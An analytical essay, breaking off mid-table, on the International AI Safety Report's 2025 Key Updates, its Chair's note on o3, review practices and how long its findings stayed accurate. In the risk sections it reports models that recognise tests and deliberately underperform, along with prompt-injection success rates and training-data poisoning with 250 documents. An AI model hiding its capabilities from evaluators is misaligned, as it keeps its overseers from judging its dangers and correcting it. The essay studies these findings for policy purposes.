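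The release also provided some evidence on the risks that Bengio had left open. OpenAI tested o3 for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement risks, and rated it below the company's "High" threshold in all three. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the result suggests that Bengio was right not to raise the edition's risk assessments based on test scores.

#### Two later corrections

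In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best FrontierMath score had risen from about 10% at the start of the year to about 25%, and that the best GPQA score had been about 75% in December 2024. The 10% and 75% figures are both lower than the scores OpenAI announced for o3 that December. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have counted only models that were publicly available or that outsiders had tested.

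That would be a sensible rule, and it makes a big difference. FrontierMath scores hadn't improved in ten months if one starts from OpenAI's announced 25.2%, but had more than doubled if one starts from 10%. Someone who read the Chair's note in January and then the October article would have had trouble telling which was true.

In June 2026, Epoch AI finished an audit that found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same. The released o3 was therefore probably somewhat better at mathematics than its 10% score suggests. By then o3's score was mostly of historical interest, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was scoring 87%.

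### Four ways to respond

Good evidence about o3 did not exist in time for the Paris summit, and the team could not have changed that by working harder. The first independent tests of the released model came out more than nine weeks after the summit opened, so Bengio could only offer the summit early evidence or none at all.

He could have delayed the edition until those tests were available, but it would then have come out in late April at the earliest, and the governments would have met without the document they had commissioned for the occasion. Waiting also wouldn't have solved the problem, because OpenAI released another model, o4-mini, on the same day as o3, and it did better than o3 on FrontierMath. A team that waits for evidence on the newest model will usually find that a newer one has been released by the time it's ready to publish.

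Reopening the text would have been more practical, but the team had only 40 days between the announcement and publication, with the holidays in the middle. The scores would have been easy to update, but the writers would also have had to work out what they meant for cyberattacks, biological weapons and jobs, which is hard, and the Panel would have needed to see the new passages. The result might also have been worse than the original. The writers would have put OpenAI's 25.2% into a text that experts from 30 countries had reviewed, and less than three months later Epoch AI published a figure of about 10%. Adding "as of November 2024" to the claims that o3 affected most would have been a smaller change with little risk.

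The note was quick to produce, and because Bengio signed it and kept it separate, the rest of the edition didn't depend on it. If o3 had disappointed, the team would have had to retract two pages at most. But the note bypassed the normal review and left readers to work out for themselves how it changed the rest of the report. Bengio could have helped them by listing the passages that o3 affected and the direction in which each should change. He could also have stated who measured each score and how much computing power the model used, since ARC Prize's cost figures and Chen's remark were both public by then.

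A later follow-up gives the most reliable account. Epoch AI and ARC Prize had both published their retests by 22 April, so the team could have given governments a single page in May showing which of the January claims had held up. Its follow-up, the First Key Update, didn't come out until October.

A team can combine these options. I think the note was the right decision for January, and that its main weakness was that no follow-up was planned. Bengio wrote that research on o3's safety implications would be urgent "in the coming weeks and months". If he had also promised to revisit the note once outsiders had tested the model, readers would have known that the scores were provisional and when to expect better ones.

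### The gap before the second edition

The second full edition had a slightly longer gap, from 1 December 2025 to 3 February 2026, but its contents list shows no Chair's note. Its page of key developments summarises the changes since January 2025 and doesn't cover the weeks after writing ended.

AI companies kept releasing models during those weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, too late to be included in the edition's evidence. A new model alone doesn't justify a note, or every edition would need one. Bengio wrote about o3 because it beat earlier models by a wide margin on several tests at once, and because one of the results contradicted what he and other experts had expected. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 or anything else from that winter met the same standard. A delegate at the India summit couldn't tell whether the team had looked for such results and found nothing important,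 or hadn't looked. Bengio could have settled that with one dated sentence, even one confirming only that nothing since 1 December had changed the findings.

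## What a Key Update is and the case for issuing one

The Chair's note on o3 was one person's addition to a finished text. In October 2025, the team introduced Key Updates, a more formal way to report new evidence between full editions, which a group writes with outside feedback. In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio defines them as "shorter, focused reports that highlight the most important developments between full editions". He explains that one publication a year can't keep pace with AI, because significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

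Each Key Update covers only part of the scope of a full edition. The First Key Update covers what AI systems can do and the implications for selected risks, and the Second covers safeguards and risk management. Both describe what changed after January 2025, but neither lists the passages of the January edition that no longer hold. An official who relied on a passage from that edition has to compare the documents to find out whether it still holds.

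### How it differs from the team's other documents

The Interim Report of May 2024 is easy to confuse with a Key Update because it also came out before a full edition. According to the UK government, it summarised the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and evaluated technical methods for reducing those risks. The first full edition covered roughly the same range, so the Interim Report was more like a draft of the whole. A Key Update follows a full edition and covers the subjects that have changed most.

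A Key Update reports that the world has changed, whereas a correction fixes something that was wrong when it was published. The January 2025 edition was right that the best AI systems of August 2024 solved less than half of a set of real programming problems, and the higher scores of 2025 don't make that a mistake. The Second Key Update does need a correction, because its reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework leads to the text of SB 53, the California law.

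### The argument for Key Updates

Bengio and colleagues made the case in an opinion article on the day the First Key Update came out. The colleagues are Clare and Prunkl. They don't lay the argument out step by step, but together with Bengio's forewords it comes down to four claims:

1. Important changes in AI happen within months.
2. A small team can summarise the evidence on those changes quickly.
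3. A shorter process keeps the standards that give the full editions their authority.
4. The result reaches policymakers in time to be useful.

The argument needs all four. If important changes were rare, an annual report would be enough. If summarising them took a year, an update would be no more current than an edition. If the standards fell too far, governments could read a good newsletter instead. And an update does little for policy if policymakers don't read it, however current and careful it is.

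### Important changes within months

This is the easiest claim to support. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to more than two hours by August. They also cite a study in which the share of known software vulnerabilities for which leading models could write a working attack at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-5, released about four months later, found 22.

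A higher test score isn't always an important change, though. News matters to a minister if it would alter a decision, and it's hard to know what to do differently when AI systems' score on a very hard exam rises from 5% to 26%. New safeguards against biological weapons are a better example of an important change. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections as a precaution, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they couldn't rule out that their models had reached a dangerous level of ability. A government that waited for the next full edition would have read about this in the series up to nine months later.

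Bengio and colleagues also point out that people get used to new AI abilities very quickly. In January 2025, reasoning models were new and nobody was sure how much they mattered. By October, millions of people used them every day and hardly noticed. Someone who follows AI through the news sees many small steps and may underestimate how much they add up to. A regular summary that measures change from a fixed starting point can help, even for readers who have already heard most of the news.

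### Summarising the evidence quickly

Key Updates are short, but their writers didn't save time by citing less per page. The First Key Update has 168 references in about 20 pages, or roughly eight a page. The Second has 175 in 17 pages, or roughly ten a page. The second full edition has about nine a page.

Most of the writers were already working on the second full edition and could probably use much of the same reading for a Key Update. A team starting an update from scratch would need longer, so the pace of 2025 may depend on having a full edition under way at the same time.

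Even so, the First Key Update was slightly out of date when it came out. It reports that the best systems could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the test of real programming problems. Bengio's office conceded in its press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), that the best score had passed 70% since the team finished the text. The First Key Update also lacks the vulnerability figures in the opinion article. The writers may have come across that study too late or wanted more time to check it.

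None of this is a serious failure, because press releases and opinion articles don't have to go to an international panel first and can always be a little more current. But it suggests that a shorter document, like a full edition, still needs a dated line on what has changed since it was written.

Writing fast also has drawbacks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the first full edition one week after it appeared. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, warned readers that the response lacked some obvious references because time had been so short. An individual critic can add them later without much harm, but a report that 30 governments are supposed to trust has less room for such omissions.

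### Keeping the standards of a full edition

When the UK government announced the first full edition, it based the document's authority on the number of experts and governments involved. Bengio and colleagues write that the First Key Update maintains the "high standards, expert input, and backing" of the full edition. The table compares both updates with the second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues.

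| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | Second full edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages before the references | about 20 | 17 | 156 |
| Writers | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| References | 168 | 175 | more than 1,400 |
| Individuals thanked for feedback or named as reviewers | 5 | 3 | 71 |
| Civil society organisations named as reviewers | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Companies named as reviewers | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
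| Role of the Expert Advisory Panel | technical feedback | technical feedback | technical feedback |

As with the full report, Bengio led the updates and the Panel gave feedback. The senior advisers are almost the same people, but the updates don't explain what they did. Neither update records a dissent from a Panel member or states how long the Panel had to read the drafts, so the members may all have agreed, or they may not have had time to object.

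Key Updates go without most of the outside review that a full edition receives. They are shorter and so need fewer reviewers, but they also have fewer per page. The second full edition had one individual reviewer for about every two pages, while the First Key Update had one for every four and the Second Key Update had one for nearly every six. These figures exclude the 48 organisations that reviewed only the full edition.

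The Second Key Update had 13 writers, but its publicity makes this hard to notice. In the press release, which AAP carried, Bengio's office describes the International AI Safety Report as the work of more than 100 independent experts. That figure refers to the whole series, but a reader could easily take it to mean the update.

#### What thinner review looks like in practice

The Second Key Update has a short passage on giving AI agents digital identities, so that investigators can tell which system caused some harm and who was responsible. The passage cites three sources. Tobin South edited one and co-wrote another, and Markus Anderljung co-wrote the third. South and Anderljung are also two of the three people the team thanks for feedback on the update.

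This isn't improper. The people who know a narrow subject best have usually written about it, and the passage is cautious, since the writers say it is too early to tell whether any of these ideas will work. But someone else would probably have read the passage if there had been 71 reviewers, whereas with three there may have been no outside reader with a reason to doubt that the subject deserved a passage.

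The references also contain more errors than a careful check should leave. The mistaken reference for China's framework is the most awkward, because the writers never discuss SB 53 in the text, even though it requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that the update covers. Two sources are numbered 151, and none is numbered 152. The writers cite a METR study for a statement about how companies' safety frameworks vary, but its title suggests that it forecasts what would happen if AI sped up AI research. The acknowledgements name one person, José Luis León Medina, as helping with the quality of citations in both updates and the second full edition, which is a lot to check in less than four months.

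None of these slips appears to make a finding wrong. They matter because a reader who doubts a claim needs the reference to check it, and officials are more likely to doubt claims about China than most other claims.

There are good replies to the objection that the review was too thin. All eight people thanked in the updates also reviewed the second full edition, along with many others, so much of the material had a second, wider check within a few months. If an update contained a serious error, the team could fix it in February. The team also doesn't name any company as a reviewer of the updates, and some readers will prefer a document the developers didn't comment on.

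The Australian government's account makes even this a little uncertain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources names four Australian organisations, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, as contributors to the First Key Update. The update's own list of contributors includes none of them, but all four reviewed the second full edition. The department may have copied the names from its page on that edition, or the updates may have had more reviewers than the team credited. The team could settle this by publishing a short description of how it reviews an update, as it does for a full edition.

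### How much the updates rely on AI companies

Going by the asterisks, AI companies or their staff produced 26% of the references in the First Key Update and 23% (40 of 175) in the Second.

The true shares are slightly higher, because the team left out a few asterisks. In the First Key Update, three web pages by Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind have no asterisk, and counting them raises the share to 28%. In the Second, Anthropic's documentation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an asterisk in the text but not in the list of references, and counting it barely changes the total.

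The rule for asterisks also has a gap. A paper that an AI company didn't publish itself gets an asterisk only if it is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for an AI company. A paper by company staff can therefore lose its asterisk when a journal publishes it. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has an asterisk in the First Key Update, which cites the company's own version, but not in the Second, which cites the version in *Nature*. Peer review is a good reason to trust a paper more, but DeepSeek is still describing its own model.

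The share varies widely by subject. In the First Key Update, 9 of the 16 sources on biological risk have an asterisk, compared with 1 of the 11 on the labour market and 1 of the 16 on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for ongoing personal relationships. This makes sense because companies test their own models for dangerous biological knowledge before release, while economists can study jobs without a company's help. But it means independent evidence is scarcest on one of the most serious risks in the update.

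These figures don't show that Key Updates rely on companies more than full editions do. Testing that would require counting the company sources among the more than 1,400 references in the second full edition, then comparing coverage of the same topics. An update on biological risk will probably have more company sources than one on jobs, however long the team spends on it.

### Do frequent updates favour technical news?

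Evidence about social effects takes much longer to arrive than test scores, so a team that reports every few months will have plenty of new scores but very little new evidence on employment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their article that social effects are harder to evaluate and take longer to study.

Dobbe had already criticised the first full edition for being too technical. Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of the software together with the people who operate it, the people it affects and the organisation around them. On this view, one can't make a model safe in isolation. For example, a model that gives accurate medical answers might still harm patients if a hospital uses it to replace the nurse who would have noticed that something was wrong. Dobbe argues that the edition acknowledges this approach but then concentrates on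 technical fixes, and that the serious limits of those fixes are unsurprising.

Dobbe wrote this eight months before the first Key Update, but the criticism seems to apply at least as well to the second. Its section on technical methods is eight pages long, while its section on institutions is less than three. A diagram shows society's resilience as the last layer of protection, but the Update leaves the subject for the full edition.

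The First Key Update is more balanced than the objection suggests. It includes sections on jobs and AI companions, and explains that AI systems still do badly at realistic office tasks. The system safety view was also present on the team, since Shalaleh Rismani, who worked on both updates, had written a paper with Dobbe on finding hazards across whole systems. Dobbe later became one of the 71 individual reviewers of the second full edition.

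Another reply is that the full edition can cover slow-moving subjects. This is true of resilience, which has a section of about eight pages in the second full edition, but not of subjects the team dropped from that edition, such as privacy and copyright.

Frequent reporting can also make a slow effect look like no effect. The First Key Update found little sign that AI had changed employment or wages overall, which was a fair summary of the available studies. But an official who read "limited" in October might not realise how little time researchers had had to measure any effect. Key Updates could reduce this problem by including an estimate of when better evidence will be available on each slow-moving subject.

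### The cost to the next full edition

The updates took time from the people most important to the second full edition. Its two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers all worked on both updates, so these nine people were producing three documents between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. The other writers had less to do, and 15 of the edition's 33 writers worked on neither update.

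It is difficult to tell whether the edition suffered, because its slightly longer publication lag could have many causes and nobody can know what the nine writers would have written with more time.

Much of the work wasn't extra, though. The second full edition opens with a page of seven key developments since January 2025. The updates had already covered at least part of six of them, including the gold-medal scores in mathematics, the precautions against biological weapons and the growing number of safety frameworks. Only the rapid and uneven adoption of AI around the world was largely new. If the writers would have had to research these subjects anyway, publishing early mainly added a round of editing and review. An update on a subject that the next edition leaves out would add more work.

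### Reaching policymakers in time

The updates are easier to read than a full edition. Each opens with a page of highlights (five in the First Key Update and six in the Second) that a busy official could read in a few minutes. According to PR Newswire, Bengio called the First Key Update a "bridge" to the edition for the India summit, so one purpose was to prepare governments for that meeting.

There is much less evidence that governments used the Key Updates. The clearest sign is that Australia's industry department published a short summary of each one for Australian citizens. The summary pages carry the same dates as the updates, but these may not be the dates the summaries were published.

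The Australian summaries also show what can go wrong when other people shorten an already short document. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources states that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and the other writers had found that at least 12 companies had frameworks by then, and that over half of these companies had announced theirs in 2025. The department's summary of the First Key Update mentions that AI systems may deceive the people testing them but omits the writers' warning that the evidence comes mainly from laboratories. The department also concludes that more work on governing AI is necessary. The writers avoided such conclusions, but governments are free to draw them, and the series is meant to help them do so.

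It is hard to find a parliament or regulator that cites either Key Update. On the day the first full edition came out, Kyle (2025), then the UK's science secretary, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. No similar letter about a Key Update seems to be public. Kyle's letter shows that the chair received the edition, but it doesn't show whether the committee used it.

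There also seems to be little independent press coverage. Three of the people who produced the First Key Update wrote the opinion article in favour of it. The Australian news agency AAP carried the press releases for both updates, but with a notice that it had no part in writing them.

This may underestimate the updates' influence. Officials often read documents without citing them, and about 30 governments had a nominee on the Panel who could see the material before the public did. The feedback process may have informed those governments better than publication did. Legislators and regulators without a contact on the Panel would have had to find the updates another way, and there is little sign that many did.

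## What the two updates of 2025 changed

The Key Updates mostly changed numbers. The table sorts 13 findings by how they have changed since the January 2025 edition. Seven have new numbers, four have new judgements about what the evidence means, one covers a new subject, and the one on employment hardly changed. The third column covers the second full edition's summary pages and its chapter on capabilities, which a busy official would probably read first. The comparison ends with that edition because no Key Update appears to have followed it.

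| Finding | Key Update | Second full edition | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26%, up from under 5% | no score | new number |
| SWE-bench Verified | over 60%, up from about 41% | in a chart only | new number |
| Time horizon | over 2 hours at 50% success | about half an hour at 80% success | new number |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | gold-medal level | the same | new number |
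| Source of recent progress | mainly methods used after initial training | the same | new judgement |
| Help with biological weapons | three developers added safeguards | "multiple" developers did | new judgement |
| Models that recognise tests | a few studies, mostly in laboratories | "more common" | new judgement |
| Overall employment | little change | no effect | none |
| AI companions | a section of their own | part of a section on human autonomy | new subject |
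| Prompt injection | about half succeed within ten attempts | harder, but still possible | new number |
| Poisoned training data | 250 documents are enough | not in the summary | new judgement |
| Open-weight models | less than a year behind | no figure in the summary | new number |
| Safety frameworks | at least 12 companies have one | 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 | new number |

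### What AI systems can do

The First Key Update reports that the best models correctly answered about 26% of the more than 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as of August 2025, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The exam came out after the January edition's cut-off, so the series had no earlier score to replace.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimates that about 30% of the exam's official chemistry and biology answers are incorrect. A model that answers one of those questions correctly gets no credit, so a perfect score in these subjects would probably require some wrong answers. The update cites the FutureHouse analysis as the first source in its reference list, but only to support a general remark about the shortcomings of AI tests. It doesn't mention the analysis beside the 26% figure or beside its chart of the scores, which uses a chemistry question as its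 example.

It is also unclear how fast the score rose. In their article of the same day, Bengio and colleagues date the score of about 5% to the beginning of 2025 rather than to models from early 2024. Both dates can be right only if scores barely moved during 2024, which would be odd given that o1 came out late that year. The gain of about 20 points took either a year and a half or about eight months, depending on the starting point.

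The two documents also use different starting points for METR's time horizon. The update starts at 18 minutes a year earlier, while the article starts at about 40 minutes in January 2025. Here both give the same pace, with the horizon doubling about every 4.4 months.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the researchers measured this with 170 tasks in software engineering and research, from bug fixes that take a person minutes to new features that take days. Success rates drop quickly as the tasks get longer. A model that succeeds on half of 2.5-hour tasks succeeds on less than a quarter of four-hour tasks. The tasks lack some of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

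The second full edition leads with the 80% horizon instead. The headline figure therefore fell from "over two hours" in the First Key Update's chapter on capabilities to "about half an hour" on the February edition's page of key developments, although the systems hadn't got worse. The lower figure suits the text better because the new edition describes what agents can do "reliably", and few people would call a system reliable if it fails half its tasks.

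The wording on the Mathematical Olympiad also became more precise. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. The First Key Update attributes this result to general-purpose models. The second full edition describes the systems as specialised for mathematical problem-solving and notes that OpenAI's was experimental and unreleased. The difference matters because a gold medal for a specialised system might not suggest similar strength in other subjects, as one for a general-purpose model would.

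In January, Bengio wrote in the Chair's note that inference scaling might overcome some limits of earlier models. The October update also reported that leading models typically combined it with a newer form of reinforcement learning, and that many of the year's biggest gains had come from methods like these. In this form of reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for reaching the correct answer. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

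That helps explain why test scores rose so much faster than performance at ordinary work. In realistic simulations of customer service, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip or buying something, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. The change also matters to any government that uses the size of a training run as a warning sign, because a model can improve a great deal without a larger training run. Size still mattered, though. The four largest training runs up to then all produced models released in 2025.

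### Was the programming score current?

The SWE-bench Verified figures are the easiest to check because OpenAI had published its own scores on the same test. The First Key Update used Epoch AI's scores of about 41% in late 2024 and over 60% by mid-2025. But OpenAI had reported 69.1% for o3 in April 2025, six months before the update came out. The chart in the Chair's note had included the even higher score that OpenAI announced in December 2024, so a reader comparing it with the October chart might have concluded that AI had become worse at programming.

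Differences in method probably explain most of this. Developers run the test with scaffolding of their choice, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. OpenAI also left out 23 tasks that wouldn't run on its systems. Epoch AI tests models from many companies itself, which makes the scores easier to compare but doesn't necessarily show each model at its best. Bengio had noted under the January chart that o3 and some other recent models benefited from better scaffolding and more computing power.

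The improvement is about the same size by either method. Epoch AI's scores rose by at least 19 points, and OpenAI's rose by about 20 points between o1 and the released o3. Mixing the two methods, by going from Epoch AI's 41% to a developer's 70%, would exaggerate the gain by about half.

Bengio's office put the best score above 70% and attributed the difference to progress made after the team finished the text. But according to developers' own figures, nearly all of that difference already existed in April. The explanation can be right only if the office meant Epoch AI's scores and those scores rose sharply within a few weeks.

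"Over 60%" was therefore correct by Epoch AI's measure but well below the scores companies were reporting. The chart's caption names Epoch AI as the source, but a sentence mentioning the companies' higher scores would have prevented the confusion.

Neither method solves the problem of memorised questions. The writers cite an analysis in which models' output overlapped word for word with SWE-bench Verified problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test designed to reduce this problem, the top reasoning model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones without tools. An official who wanted to know how well AI handled unfamiliar programming problems would have learned more from that result than from the headline score.

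### What changed in the assessment of risks

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent had reached a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind added safeguards that year because it judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to count as an early warning sign.

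This distinction disappeared within six weeks. The Second Key Update states that all three companies had been unable to rule out misuse, and the second full edition is similarly brief. The shorter wording is easier to read, but it omits that one of the three companies, unlike the other two, reported a positive sign of danger.

The update also cites an outside study of the same risk, in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at solving problems with virology laboratory protocols. It notes that many studies in this area lack peer review or independent replication, and that experts still disagree about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker. The new judgement therefore came mostly from the developers. The update reports that companies had become more cautious, but it does not conclude that the danger already existed.

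The team changed its judgement more on models that recognise tests. The October update described a small number of studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, for example by deliberately doing badly, but it stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories. By February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that such behaviour had "become more common" and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

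This is the clearest case of an update that came too early to include the full warning. It also affects the finding on biological weapons, because the developers relied on pre-release tests to decide which safeguards a model needed. If a model can hide what it knows during those tests, a reassuring result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

The second full edition is less precise about cyberattacks than the October update. The update describes a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws created for the competition, and fixed 61%. The February executive summary gives the figure as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Both can be accurate, since organisers can plant flaws in real programs. But calculating a percentage requires knowing the total, and nobody knows how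 many undiscovered flaws ordinary software contains. The summary also omits the 61% that were fixed, the result that matters most to defenders.

The finding on jobs stayed much the same, but its wording became more confident. The October update cites studies that found "no discernible" effect on overall employment or wages. The February executive summary states that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment". The October wording is better, because a study may be too small or too early to detect an effect. Both documents mention signs of trouble for young workers in jobs that AI affects heavily, and the later one gives writing as an example.

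AI companions are the only clearly new subject in the two updates. The January edition's contents list has no section on them, while the First Key Update has a short one. Some of these services report tens of millions of active users. The update cites research on possible benefits, such as less loneliness, alongside research on emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm. The February edition moves the subject into a longer section on human autonomy and reports that a small share of users show increased loneliness and less social contact. The First Key Update therefore alerted governments to the subject before there was much evidence to assess.

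### What the second update added on safeguards

The Second Key Update defines prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. It reports that attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7% per attempt. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, because an attacker has little reason to stop after one failure and can learn from each.

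The success rates come from AI developers, and the writers took the chart's data from a study by Zou and colleagues that Anthropic had cited. The rates had been falling, but only "slightly" according to the main text. The highlights page omits that word. According to its caption, the chart covers models from April 2024 to July 2025, but it also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

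The experiment with 250 malicious documents changed estimates of how much an attacker needs. The second Key Update reports that such attacks take relatively few resources whatever the model's size, even though larger models learn from more text and the malicious documents make up a smaller share of it. It cautiously suggests that defeating safeguards may be starting to take fewer resources than building and maintaining them. One experiment and a few studies of further training are weak support for such a broad claim.

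The finding that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones matters more alongside the October update. Between May and August 2025, three developers decided that their newest models needed extra protection against weapons misuse. If the gap was under a year, anyone might be able to download a comparable model by about August 2026. The updates also report that people with the right skills can often undo the safeguards in open-weight models, although removing dangerous material before training looks more promising. The August 2026 estimate assumes that open-weight models catch up as quickly in biology as they do in general, which neither update establishes.

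The 12 companies with safety frameworks are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. If the number more than doubled to 12 during 2025, at most five companies had a framework when the year began. In February, the wording changed to 12 companies that "published or updated" a framework in 2025, which is a different claim because a company could have a framework and not update it that year. Both claims are true if every company with an older framework updated it in 2025, but the summary doesn't explain this.

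None of the 12 companies on the list is Chinese. Even DeepSeek is absent, though its R1 had shown how good an open-weight model could be. Chinese developers may have other procedures, and the update covers China's national framework, but a government could easily take "12 companies" to mean most of the industry and overlook the absence of Chinese companies.

Having a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company follows it. The update cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Many frameworks don't explain how a given capability would lead to harm, so it is hard to tell whether a threshold is set at the right level. The press release, which AAP carried, described the frameworks' effectiveness in practice as uncertain.

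Since January, the EU had introduced a code of practice for general-purpose AI, China had published version 2.0 of its safety framework, and the G7 and OECD had set up a system for companies to report on their own practices. Most of these measures were too new to judge. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations in the reporting system found that few fully disclosed their methods or systematically checked whether their safeguards matched what happened in the real world.

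### What the second full edition kept

The scores rose a lot in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues' list of what AI can't do hardly changed. The February 2026 list still includes household work with a robot, consistently avoiding false statements and projects lasting several days. It also adds problems that need new insight and equally good performance in languages with little presence online. In their account of what AI can do, graduate-level "textbook" mathematics and science became graduate-level "exam-style" problems.

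The new numbers still have value, since a system can get much better at two-hour tasks and still fail at a project lasting several days. But a minister would have underestimated the progress from the lists alone and overestimated it from the scores alone. The October update was useful partly because it put the scores and the failures at ordinary office work in the same few pages.

The first chart in the October update used results from Humanity's Last Exam, but the edition's chapter on capabilities does not mention the exam. The chapter relies on other tests, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, which have the advantage of appearing in the series since January 2025. A government that had started to follow Humanity's Last Exam would have had to find the next score in another source.

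The February edition is also less definite about the future than the October article, in which Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off. The edition presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from a halt in progress to rapid acceleration, and reports little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The same three people led both. They could commit to a view in an opinion article, but an edition that dozens of governments support has to reflect disagreement among experts.

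#### How much sooner readers learned it

Readers who relied on the series alone got the first update's findings 111 days before the next edition came out, and the second's 70 days before. The second update was almost a preview of that edition, which stopped taking evidence six days later. Most of the underlying facts were already public. Anthropic had announced its safeguards in May, and the Olympiad results had been in the news in July. The updates collected such results and their caveats in one place, which is useful to officials who don't have time to read a company's technical documentation.

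Some of that early information was also less complete than what came later. The warning about models that recognise tests was weaker in October than in February, and the later account of the Olympiad was more exact. However, the first update gave details about the cyber competition and the safeguards against biological weapons that the later summary left out.

The updates contained nothing on several subjects that the February edition covers. That edition has new forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, the OECD's scenarios, and an estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It also has the section on societal resilience that the team had held back from the second update. A health ministry that wanted advice on absorbing the damage from an AI-related attack, rather than preventing one, had to wait the full 370 days between editions.

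## How long the findings stayed accurate

By December 2026, AI systems had repeatedly broken into simulated company networks without human help. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI could not reliably carry out such attacks. Their finding that AI had no visible effect on overall employment hardly needed changing over the same months. Both findings came from the same document and went through the same review, so the difference in how long they stayed accurate must come mostly from their subjects.

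### False, misleading or just imprecise

A finding is overtaken when later evidence makes it false or misleading. For example, the finding that AI systems cannot do a certain task becomes false on the day one of them does it.

Many findings can't become false, because the writers dated or hedged them. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the best score on Humanity's Last Exam as about 26% "as of August 2025". Such a finding can still become misleading, meaning that someone who relies on it today would make a worse decision than someone with newer evidence. For example, an employer who relies on an old figure for how long AI agents can work unaided may supervise them too little, even though the figure was correct for its date.

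A finding is merely imprecise if its number has changed but a policymaker would still make the same decision. A rise from 60% to 70% on a programming test might matter to a software company choosing between two products, but the series is written for policymakers.

### A survival test from medicine

Medicine has the same problem, because doctors may rely for years on a systematic review, which pools the trials of a treatment, while new trials come out. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) studied 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, with a median of 13 studies per review. For each review, they looked for the first later evidence important enough to justify an update, which they call a signal.

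The study used survival analysis, which researchers also use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. A review "survives" until its first signal. A review with no signal by the end of the study counts as having survived at least that long, so the researchers can include it without assuming that it will last forever.

The median review lasted 5.5 years before a signal appeared, but 23% had one within two years and 15% within one year. For 7%, the signal appeared before the review was published. Only 4% had a signal within a year of the end of their literature search, so at least 3% of the reviews must have taken more than a year after the search to be published. By comparison, Bengio's team needs only about two months.

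The appendix, *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, explains what counts as a signal. The most serious signals mean that nobody would want doctors to act on the review, for example because good new evidence points the other way. A less serious signal, such as evidence that a drug doesn't work in certain patients, leaves the conclusion standing but could change some decisions. A change of at least half in the size of the main effect also counts, such as when a review found that a drug cuts deaths by 30% and the updated figure is 10%.

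The most serious kind of change roughly corresponds to a false finding, the lesser kind to a misleading one, and a change too small to count as either to an imprecise one. A later medical study, *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, used four grades: "still valid", "possibly out-of-date", "probably out-of-date" and "out-of-date". Finer grades like these suit a panel of specialists. Shojania and colleagues list their lack of specialists in each subject as a limitation, and the grades below have the same weakness.

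### Ten findings and what happened to them

The table shows the test results for four findings from the Key Updates and six from the second full edition. Time elapsed is the interval between publication and the later evidence.

| Finding | Published | Later evidence | Time elapsed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best models solve over 60% of SWE-bench Verified | 15 October 2025 | Over 70%, the same day | 0 days | Imprecise |
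| Agents succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours | 15 October 2025 | 6 successes in 10 on a 20-hour task, May 2026 | 210 days | Misleading |
| Experts see a 50% chance of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 3 February 2026 | 87%, by June 2026 | about 4 months | Misleading |
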